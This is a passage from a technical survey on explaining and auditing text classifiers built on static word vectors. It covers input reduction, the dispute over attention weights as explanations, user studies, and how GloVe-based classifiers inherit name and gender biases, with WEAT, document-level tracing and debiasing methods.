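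People could not do the same with the reduced text. Their score on questions about a passage fell from 81 to 32 when the question was reduced, and their accuracy on sentence pairs in which the second follows from the first fell from 76% to 28%. Asked to choose between the reduced text and text with words deleted at random, they split almost evenly.

Feng and colleagues blame the models more than the attribution method, because ordinary training doesn't teach a network to be uncertain about fragments of text. When they trained the models further to be uncertain about reduced texts, accuracy on complete texts hardly changed, but the average length of reduced questions about a passage rose from 2.3 to 5.0 words, and people's scores on these questions rose to 52.

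The word scores were unstable too. In a question about which company won a free advertisement, deleting a single unimportant word changed "advertisement" from the most important word to the least important. A ranking based on the complete text therefore may not hold once a masking test starts removing words. One remedy is to retrain the classifier after each round of removal, so that it is also trained on incomplete texts. Bastings and colleagues cite a 2021 study that did this with LSTMs and, like them, found that the best method depends on the task.

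Input reduction can leave very few words even when a classifier is behaving reasonably. Reducing "great boring film" for the averaging classifier leaves "great", and the probability of a favourable review rises from 0.53 to 0.89. This follows from the classifier's word scores, and people would make the same prediction from "great" alone. Feng and colleagues also applied input reduction to sentiment analysis and report similar results, but they chose their three main tasks because a one-word question obviously contains too little information.

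### The dispute over attention weights

Many LSTM classifiers of the late 2010s had a built-in set of word scores. Instead of using only the last state of the LSTM, they took a weighted average of the states at all words:

$$\bar{h} = \sum_{t=1}^{n}\alpha_t h_t, \qquad z = \theta\cdot\bar{h}$$

Here $h_t$ is the state at word $t$, $\theta$ holds the output weights, and the attention weights $\alpha_t$ are positive and sum to 1. A small trained layer computes the attention weights separately for each text. Researchers often coloured the words of a text by attention weight and presented the result as an explanation.

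Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued against treating attention weights as explanations, using two kinds of experiment. They first compared attention weights with the absolute value of gradient times input, computed with the attention weights held fixed. Across seven classification tasks, the average rank correlation for bidirectional LSTMs ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, where 1 means that both measures rank the words in the same order. In a simpler model that applies one layer to each word vector separately and then takes an attention-weighted average, the correlations were 0.65 to 0.81.

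The formula explains part of this difference. In the simpler model, $h_t$ depends only on word $t$, so each word contributes $\alpha_t(\theta\cdot h_t)$ to the logit. Gradient times input is essentially this product, so it is bound to correlate with the attention weight, which is one of its factors. But even in this model, the attention weight alone doesn't determine the contribution, and the word with the most attention can contribute nothing. Suppose "film", "boring" and "great" have attention weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their values of $\theta\cdot h_t$ are 0, −1.7 and 2.1. Their contributions are then 0, −0.51 and 0.21. In an LSTM, the state at "film" also contains information about other words, so its attention weight can't be attributed to "film" alone.

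Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights of trained networks and kept everything else fixed. In a negative film review, the network attended mainly to "waste". A different set of weights, which emphasised "was", gave the same predicted probability of 0.01. Randomly shuffling the original weights typically changed the output by only 0.006. They concluded that one cannot say the network made its prediction because it attended to "waste". The main exception was the detection of diabetes in hospital records, where a few words strongly indicate the diagnosis and shuffling the weights changed positive predictions a lot.

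Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that the alternative weights did not come from any trained network. Jain and Wallace had searched for them separately for each text, which leaves much freedom when a review has 179 words and the output is a single number. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained a second LSTM to imitate the first one's predictions on all texts while attending to different words. On IMDB reviews it succeeded, with an F1 score of 0.906 and attention weights that differed from the first LSTM's by well over half the maximum possible amount. A trained network can therefore produce alternative weights, though they were less extreme than the earlier search had suggested.

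"Attention is not not Explanation" also tests whether an LSTM's attention weights contain useful information by using them in a simpler network, which processes each word separately and takes a weighted average of the results. On IMDB reviews, the simpler network's F1 score was 0.863 with equal weights, 0.888 with weights it learned itself, and 0.905 with the LSTM's weights. The score fell to 0.700 with weights from a network trained to imitate the LSTM's predictions using different attention weights. Trained attention weights thus pick out words that help another classifier, even if other weights could produce the LSTM's predictions.

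Attention was unnecessary on some tasks. Fixing all attention weights at the same value lowered the F1 score only from 0.964 to 0.960 for separating business from world news, and from 0.942 to 0.934 for separating baseball from hockey. Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped these tasks because it makes little sense to explain a prediction by a component that the classifier does not need.

This evidence is mostly indirect for classifiers built on GloVe vectors. Jain and Wallace used fastText vectors for film reviews and newsgroup posts, and trained their own vectors for hospital records. The only single-text classification task for which they name GloVe is telling business news from world news, where attention hardly matters. Wiegreffe and Pinter used the same data and LSTM design. But neither argument depends on how the word vectors were produced, so there is little reason to expect a different outcome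 with GloVe.

Later work mostly tried to improve attention or clarify the terms of the dispute. *Order in the Court* (2021) lists attempts to make attention weights more faithful or plausible, for example by making them sparse, and cites a paper that questions the need for attention as an explanation when attribution methods exist. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) observes that both sides had relied mainly on experiments and compares attention with attribution methods mathematically. The subject is still open, and *A Study of the Plausibility of Attention between RNN Encoders* (2025) examines attention in recurrent networks that judge pairs of sentences, though plausibility is an easier standard to meet than faithfulness.

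### Experiments with human users

Researchers can also test explanations by measuring how well people perform tasks with them. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019) designed three such tasks in *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*. Their classifier was a convolutional network on frozen 200-dimensional GloVe vectors, one of the few test cases in which training left the embedding table unchanged. They trained it on Amazon reviews and on scientific abstracts from computer science, mathematics and physics, and compared nine explanation methods, two of which chose words or phrases at random.

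In the first task, people saw the same text twice, with highlights from two classifiers that had predicted the same class, and chose the more reasonable classifier. One classifier was deliberately made worse. For Amazon reviews, the worse classifier had trained for only one pass through the data and had an F1 score of 0.81, compared with 0.90 for the better one. For abstracts, the worse classifier's training examples for each field came from one narrow speciality, such as quantum physics for physics.

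In the second task, people saw only the highlighted words or phrases and guessed the class. When the classifier was wrong, the explanation scored points if people guessed the same wrong class. In the third, people saw the evidence for and against an uncertain prediction, along with its probability, and guessed the correct class. Correct answers earned one point if confident and half a point if hesitant, and wrong answers lost the same amounts. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni report that the methods differed in how well they served each purpose.

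The first task comes closest to testing faithfulness, because an explanation can reveal the worse classifier only if it reflects some difference between the two. But people must also recognise that difference. If the worse classifier relied on a misleading word that looks sensible, a faithful explanation would lead people to choose the wrong classifier. In the second task, a method could do well by picking words that are typical of the predicted class, whether or not the classifier used them. The third task measures usefulness, and an explanation can be useful without being faithful, as Jacovi and Goldberg show with a hypothetical case of random highlights.

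Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni also argue against simply comparing explanations with words that people marked, because a mismatch can mean that the explanation is poor, that the classifier is inaccurate, or that it reasons differently from people. Atanasova and colleagues are sceptical of user studies, which they say show low agreement between participants and mostly capture what participants find reasonable.

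### Evaluations since 2025

Recent evaluations mostly test transformers, so they neither confirm nor overturn the results for networks on static vectors. Some also repeat the problems of the older tests. Mihaila and colleagues compared their version of LIME, in which a language model fills the gaps left by removed words, with four other methods on BERT classifiers. Although they speak of fidelity, they measured agreement with people, using the probability that a word people marked gets a higher score than an unmarked one. A random ranking would score about 0.5.

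On film-review sentences, Mihaila and colleagues' method scored 0.681 and integrated gradients scored 0.665. This gap is negligible because the test has only 50 sentences per dataset. They also included only texts that the classifier had labelled correctly. This excludes misclassified texts, where the classifier is most likely to rely on something people would not mark and where a developer most needs a faithful explanation.

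The largest reported improvement, 135% over ordinary LIME, was for recognising ungrammatical sentences. The new method scored 0.598, which puts ordinary LIME at about 0.25. A ranking with no information would have scored about 0.5, so ordinary LIME must have consistently placed the marked words near the bottom. Reversing its order would have given about 0.75, more than any other method in the comparison is reported to have reached on that task. The cause may again be the signs of LIME's word scores. If deleting an ungrammatical word leaves a fragment that the classifier scores as even less grammatical, LIME will treat that word as evidence that the sentence is grammatical.

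## What a classifier inherits from the text behind its vectors

A classifier built on pretrained vectors can score words in ways its labelled examples don't explain, because the vectors carry associations from the text they were trained on. Robyn Speer, who works on the knowledge graph ConceptNet, demonstrated this in July 2017 with a small sentiment classifier. It scored some people's names and some national cuisines higher than others, although Speer had trained it only on words of praise and criticism. Researchers can partly trace such associations to individual documents, but it is harder to predict from the vectors alone how a classifier will treat people.

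### Speer's sentiment classifier

In the ConceptNet tutorial *How to make a racist AI without really trying*, Speer took the easiest common option at every step. Speer downloaded GloVe vectors for about 1.9 million words, trained on 42 billion tokens of web text. The labels came from a published list of positive and negative English words, which Iyyer and colleagues also used. Speer held out 10% of these words and fitted a logistic regression to the vectors of the rest, keeping the vectors frozen. The regression classified 95% of the held-out words correctly, with logits such as 8.7 for "easygoing" and −10.9 for "totalitarian".

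To score a text, Speer averaged the logits of its words, which gives the same result as an averaging classifier with a linear output. These are some of the scores:

| Text | Score |
|---|---|
| this example is pretty cool | 3.89 |
| this example is okay | 2.80 |
| meh, this example sucks | −1.18 |
| Let's go get Italian food | 2.04 |
| Let's go get Chinese food | 1.41 |
| Let's go get Mexican food | 0.39 |
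| My name is Emily | 2.23 |
| My name is Heather | 1.40 |
| My name is Yvette | 0.98 |
| My name is Shaniqua | −0.47 |

"Emily" and "Heather" are on a list of names typical of white Americans, and "Yvette" and "Shaniqua" are on a list of names typical of Black Americans. If we convert the scores to probabilities, the sentence with "Emily" has a 0.90 chance of being favourable and the one with "Shaniqua" has a 0.38 chance, so changing the name reverses the prediction.

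### What the word scores explain

The four sentences about names differ in one word, so attribution correctly assigns the whole gap of 2.70 between "Emily" and "Shaniqua" to the name. Each word supplies a quarter of the average, so the scores of the two names differ by 10.8, about the distance between "world-famous" (6.9) and "fragile" (−4.0). In a review of a hundred words, swapping one name for the other would change the logit by only 0.11.

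But the attribution does not explain why the vector of "Shaniqua" lies where it does. A name's score is $u\cdot w$, where $u$ holds the regression weights and $w$ is the name's vector, so a low score means only that the vector lies towards the negative words along $u$. The name may often occur near negative words on web pages, or near other words that do. It may also be so rare that its position is largely noise. Because the training list contained no names, the regression weights might be arbitrary in the directions that distinguish names from each other. Speer tested something close to this last possibility by adding 800 neutral words to the training list, and the results hardly changed.

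Two names could score differently by chance, so Speer scored 153 names from four groups: white, Black, Hispanic, and Arab or Muslim. Group accounted for 21% of the variation in scores. The F-statistic, which compares variation between groups with variation within them, was 13.0. If the groups did not differ, a value that high would occur about once in eight million cases. Most of the variation was still within groups. "Alya", from the Arab or Muslim list, scored 3.9, compared with 2.2 for "Megan" and 0.4 for "Hank".

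### Other vectors, other names

Speer repeated the experiment with word2vec vectors trained on news and with ConceptNet Numberbatch, which combines word vectors with a knowledge graph and includes a step to reduce prejudice. Sweeney and Najafian, in *A Transparent Framework for Evaluating Unintended Demographic Bias in Word Embeddings*, turned the same design into a measure called relative negative sentiment bias, or RNSB. They trained a logistic regression on frozen vectors of opinion words, then used it to compute the probability that each of a set of terms, such as nationalities, is negative. Dividing these probabilities by their sum gives each term a share. RNSB is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of these shares from equal shares, so it is zero if all terms have the same probability.

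| Vectors | Accuracy on held-out words | F-statistic, names | RNSB, national origin | RNSB, religion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 95.0% | 13.0 | 0.62 | 0.37 |
| word2vec | 94.3% | 15.6 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| ConceptNet Numberbatch | 97.5% | 3.8 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

Numberbatch does best on every measure. Word2vec looks slightly worse than GloVe on names, but GloVe looks about three times as bad as word2vec on nationalities and religions, so the amount of bias in a table evidently depends on the words tested. Also, RNSB reflects only the ratios between the probabilities. Two terms with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 get the same value, 0.37, as two terms with 0.09 and 0.01, although the classifier labels both of the latter as favourable.

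Speer concludes from Numberbatch's higher accuracy that reducing prejudice involves no trade-off. The comparison does not fully support this, because Numberbatch, unlike the other tables, also draws on a knowledge graph, which may have raised its accuracy. ConceptNet's developers also use these lists of names to check each release for bias, so the lists are not an independent test.

When some readers objected that nobody builds serious classifiers this way, Speer replied in ConceptNet's *You weren't supposed to actually implement it, Google* (2017), which criticises Perspective API, a service that rates the toxicity of online comments. According to ConceptNet, the service's developers attributed the higher toxicity scores of names such as "DeShawn" to their handling of words outside the vocabulary, which lacked those names but included all the names typical of white Americans. If they are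 right, the position of the names' vectors did not cause the higher scores, but people whose names were missing from the vocabulary still got the worse scores.

### Measuring associations in the vectors

Speer's lists of white and Black names come from *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases* (Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan, 2016), which introduced the word embedding association test (WEAT), a test that needs no classifier. A version of the paper appeared in *Science* in 2017. WEAT is modelled on the implicit association test from psychology, which measures, for example, how much faster people sort words when flowers and pleasant words share a key than when insects and pleasant words do.

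WEAT takes two sets of target words, $X$ and $Y$, and two sets of attribute words, $A$ and $B$. The association of a word $w$ is its average cosine with the words in $A$ minus its average cosine with those in $B$:

$$s(w,A,B) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a\in A}\cos(w,a) - \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b\in B}\cos(w,b)$$

The effect size is the average of $s$ over $X$ minus its average over $Y$, divided by the standard deviation of $s$ over all the target words. It can't exceed 2. Suppose two science words have associations with male terms of 0.10 and 0.06, and two arts words have −0.02 and −0.06. The averages differ by 0.12, the standard deviation is 0.063, and the effect size is 1.9. To get a p-value, one randomly divides the target words into two equal sets many times and counts how often the difference between the sets is larger than the difference between $X$ and $Y$.

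Caliskan-Islam and colleagues applied the test to the GloVe table trained on 840 billion tokens, using word lists from the psychological studies:

| Target words | Attribute words | Effect size, people | Effect size, GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|
| flowers, insects | pleasant, unpleasant | 1.35 | 1.50 |
| instruments, weapons | pleasant, unpleasant | 1.66 | 1.53 |
| European-American, African-American names | pleasant, unpleasant | 1.17 | 1.41 |
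| male, female names | career, family | 0.72 | 1.81 |
| mathematics, arts | male, female | 0.82 | 1.06 |
| science, arts | male, female | 1.47 | 1.24 |

The two columns of effect sizes agree in direction, but their sizes are not comparable because the human figures measure variation among people and the GloVe figures measure variation among words. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (2018) repeated the comparison of names using larger lists of emotional words and confirmed the result, but found no clear difference in sentiment between men's and women's names. Vallebueno and colleagues can also test whether such a difference in GloVe exceeds the uncertainty of the vectors.

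An association in the vectors can be accurate. Across 50 occupations, the strength of the association between an occupation's name and female terms had a correlation of 0.90 with the share of women among American workers in that occupation. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues therefore call any such regularity a bias and use "prejudice" only for the harmful ones, which no calculation on the vectors can identify.

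WEAT is closely related to a linear classifier. If all vectors have length one, a cosine is a dot product, and the association becomes

$$s(w,A,B) = w\cdot(\bar{a} - \bar{b})$$

where $\bar{a}$ and $\bar{b}$ are the average vectors of the two attribute sets. This is the logit of a classifier whose weights are the difference between the average pleasant and the average unpleasant word. Speer's regression learned its weights from a longer list, but it ranks names in much the same way. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues had in fact predicted the result, for a hypothetical tool that adds up the sentiment of the words in film reviews and so rates a film partly by the names of its actors.

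### Tracing an association to documents

Marc-Etienne Brunet and colleagues asked which documents cause a WEAT result. They define a document's contribution as the effect size with the full corpus minus the effect size after removing that document and retraining. Retraining GloVe once per document is infeasible, so *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* derives an approximation.

Like GloVe-V, it holds the context vectors $\tilde{w}_j$ and all the constants fixed. Let $X'$ be the count matrix without the document. The new vector of word $i$ is then approximately

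$$w_i' = w_i - H_i^{-1}\big(g_i(X') - g_i(X)\big)$$

$$g_i(X) = \sum_j f(X_{ij})\big(w_i\cdot\tilde{w}_j + b_i + \tilde{b}_j - \log X_{ij}\big)\tilde{w}_j, \qquad H_i = \sum_j f(X_{ij})\,\tilde{w}_j\tilde{w}_j^{\top}$$

Here $g_i$ is, up to a factor of 2, the gradient of the loss for word $i$. Removing a document changes the counts, so the old vector no longer fits them best, and $H_i^{-1}$ converts the change in the gradient into a shift of the vector. This shift needs to be computed only for words in the WEAT lists whose counts the document affects, which makes it feasible to test every document in a corpus.

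Brunet and colleagues tested this method on 29,344 articles from Simple English Wikipedia and 1.4 million *New York Times* articles from 1987 to 2007. The effect of removing one document is too small to distinguish from the variation in WEAT results between training runs, so they removed sets of documents, retrained GloVe and compared the results with the predictions. Predicted and actual results correlated with an $r^2$ of at least 0.985 in all four combinations of corpus and test, although the method underestimated changes large enough to reverse the association.

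For the association of science with men and arts with women, they also compared their method with a simpler one that looks only at how a document changes the pointwise mutual information of the words. These are the changes in the effect size on Wikipedia after removing the articles that each method picked:

| Articles removed | Picked by mutual information | Picked by the approximation |
|---|---|---|
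| 10 | −4% | −40% |
| 30 | −23% | −57% |
| 100 | −50% | −147% |
| 300 | −67% | −187% |

A change beyond −100% means the association reversed. Removing 1,000 *New York Times* articles, or 0.07% of the total, was enough to reverse it.

Most of the influential articles are ones a reader would expect. Obituaries of male astronomers and a list of new members of the Academy of Sciences, nearly all men, were among those that strengthened the association. An article about the obstacles women face in astronomy was among those that weakened it most. Some of the most influential articles contained none of the science or arts words in the test, only related ones, so a search for sentences that join "she" and "physics" would have missed them.

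The reversal is easy more because of how WEAT works than because of what the newspaper contains. "Astronomy" and "hers" are the rarest words in their lists, and many of the influential articles contain one or the other. The rarer a test word was, the more its position shifted when documents were removed. Since WEAT counts every word in a list equally, removing a few articles can change the average by moving a few rare words. This can leave the association of other science words with gender unchanged, just as analogies still hold after the pairs they relate are removed.

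The method would also work for Speer's classifier. With the regression weights fixed, a document's effect on a name's score is approximately $u\cdot(w_i - w_i')$. The calculation would require the count matrix for the web pages used to train the GloVe vectors, and it might trace a rare name's score to a handful of pages.

### From biased vectors to biased predictions

Speer's scores and WEAT are nearly the same calculation, so their agreement is weak evidence about classifiers trained on labelled texts. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) directly tested the connection between bias measured in embeddings and bias in the systems that use them. They made many versions of word2vec and fastText tables with weaker or stronger gender associations. For some, they cut the number of training sentences that fitted or contradicted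 a stereotype. For others, they adjusted the vectors after training, moving chosen pairs of words closer together and other pairs further apart.

They measured each version with WEAT, using lists of words for careers, mathematics and science. Then they trained Kim's convolutional network on the frozen vectors to detect abusive tweets, and compared its precision and recall on tweets aimed at men and at women. They also tested coreference resolution, in which a program decides whom a pronoun refers to. In this task, bias means that the program does better on sentences in which the physician is "he" and the secretary "she" than on the reverse.

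The study found no dependable relationship between the two measures across all tasks. In coreference, they had a moderate positive correlation with word2vec but none with fastText. In English hate speech detection, they had no overall correlation. For recall, the correlation was moderately positive among embedding tables altered after training and moderately negative among those trained on thinned text. Even the unaltered tables gave opposite results. With fastText, precision was 10 points higher for tweets aimed at men, while with word2vec it was 4 points lower.

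Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, objected that the two measures concerned different biases. For example, an association of mathematics with men need not affect how a program handles physicians and secretaries. They repeated the experiment with 45 tables per setting, again frozen, and took the WEAT words from each task's test data. For coreference, the rank correlation between WEAT and the program's bias rose to between 0.83 and 0.91, compared with between −0.22 and 0.11 for the old lists. For hate speech, it stayed between −0.23 and 0.33 with the matched words, whether the groups were men and women or white and African-American writers.

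The high correlations need careful interpretation because, with the matched lists, Katô and Miyao changed both which words they measured and which words' vectors they altered. They moved the vectors of "physician" and "he" themselves, which the coreference program has to compare. This establishes that an association between particular words carries over to a program that links those words. It doesn't mean that one general test can certify an embedding table, and even at a WEAT value of zero, the program's F1 scores differed by about 0.1.

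Several features of text classification weaken the link between WEAT scores and classifier bias. WEAT divides by the standard deviation of the associations, so its effect size stays the same if every association is a tenth as large, but a classifier's logit would change by only a tenth as much. The classifier learns its weights from labels, and they may point in a direction unrelated to the WEAT word lists. In a long text, a single name has little effect on the prediction. Katô and Miyao suggest that hate speech also depends less on single words, since a tweet can contain a hateful word without being hate speech. A gap in precision or recall also depends on which tweets lie close to the decision threshold.

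Other studies found that changes in the vectors affect predictions. *Joint Multiclass Debiasing of Word Embeddings* (2020) reports that reducing bias in the vectors substantially lowered the variance of predicted sentiment. *Debiasing Embeddings for Reduced Gender Bias in Text Classification* (2019) reports that debiased vectors can make a text classifier less fair, but that a stronger form of debiasing improved fairness and kept accuracy high. Because a lower bias score for the vectors does not guarantee a fairer classifier, a developer has to test the finished classifier, for example by swapping names in real texts.

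Speer, Sweeney and Najafian, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues, and Katô and Miyao all used frozen vectors, so their results do not show what happens when the vectors are fine-tuned. Fine-tuning could weaken an inherited association for names that are common in the labelled texts, or replace it with one from the labels. Names that never occur in those texts would keep their pretrained vectors, and these names are likely to be those of smaller groups.

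### Removing a direction

If bias lies along a direction in the vector space, deleting that direction might remove the bias. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) developed this idea in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, using word2vec vectors trained on news. They ranked occupations along the line from "she" to "he". The occupations at the "she" end included "homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist", and those at the "he" end included "maestro", "skipper" and "protege".

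To estimate the gender direction $g$, they took the differences between ten pairs such as "she" and "he" and calculated their first principal component. For every word that is not gendered by definition, they then removed the part of the vector that lies along $g$, where $g$ has length one:

$$w' = w - (w\cdot g)\,g$$

The vectors for "queen" and "brother" keep their gender information. A further step makes each neutral word equally close to both members of pairs like "grandmother" and "grandfather". Bolukbasi and colleagues report that the vectors remained about as good as before at solving analogies and grouping related words.

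Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, argued that deleting the gender direction from word vectors hides gender bias instead of removing it. For example, suppose the first of two coordinates is the gender direction, and "nurse" is (0.6, 0.7), "receptionist" (0.5, 0.8) and "captain" (−0.6, −0.5). Deleting the first coordinate leaves 0.7, 0.8 and −0.5. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist" and far from "captain". A classifier trained on past hiring decisions could learn to rank applicants higher for low values of the remaining coordinate, and so favour men without using the deleted one.

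Gonen and Goldberg measured how much gender information remains in real embedding tables. They tested the vectors of Bolukbasi and colleagues and GN-GloVe, a version of GloVe trained to concentrate gender in the last coordinate so that users can drop that coordinate. They took the 1,000 words with the strongest original gender associations, excluding words such as "mother", and clustered them into two groups without using labels. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 such words to predict the original associations of 4,000 others.

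| Vectors | Clusters match gender, before | Clusters match gender, after | Classifier accuracy, before | Classifier accuracy, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec, direction removed | 99.9% | 92.5% | 98.3% | 88.9% |
| GN-GloVe | 100% | 85.6% | 98.7% | 96.5% |

The clusters suggest that a linear text classifier could recover as much as their non-linear classifier did, because k-means, the clustering method, separates two clusters by a flat boundary, which a linear classifier can also draw. However, the tests used only the most strongly associated words and involved no text classification. They show that the information is available to a classifier, but whether a particular classifier uses it depends on its labels.

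The criticism also explains why Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues did not use this kind of removal, which they expected to change WEAT scores without changing the classifier's behaviour. Numberbatch is a partial counterexample. Its debiasing step extends the method of Bolukbasi and colleagues to several kinds of prejudice, and the differences between names became much smaller, though they did not disappear (p = 0.012).

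In *Transparent Semantic Spaces*, Fabregat-Hernández, Palanca and Botti (2025) propose a mathematical approach to correcting biases before the vectors are made. They describe a text by the probabilities with which its expressions extend each other, and compare two words by how similar these probabilities are. They propose to calculate biases from this description and correct them there, so that any table of vectors made from it would start from the corrected version.

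An averaging classifier on frozen vectors allows a more direct repair. Speer suggests that a person could review the inferred word scores and set unjustified ones to zero. A name with a score of zero then affects the prediction only by making the text one word longer. The reviewer would have to think of every word that stands in for a group, including "Mexican" as well as "Shaniqua".
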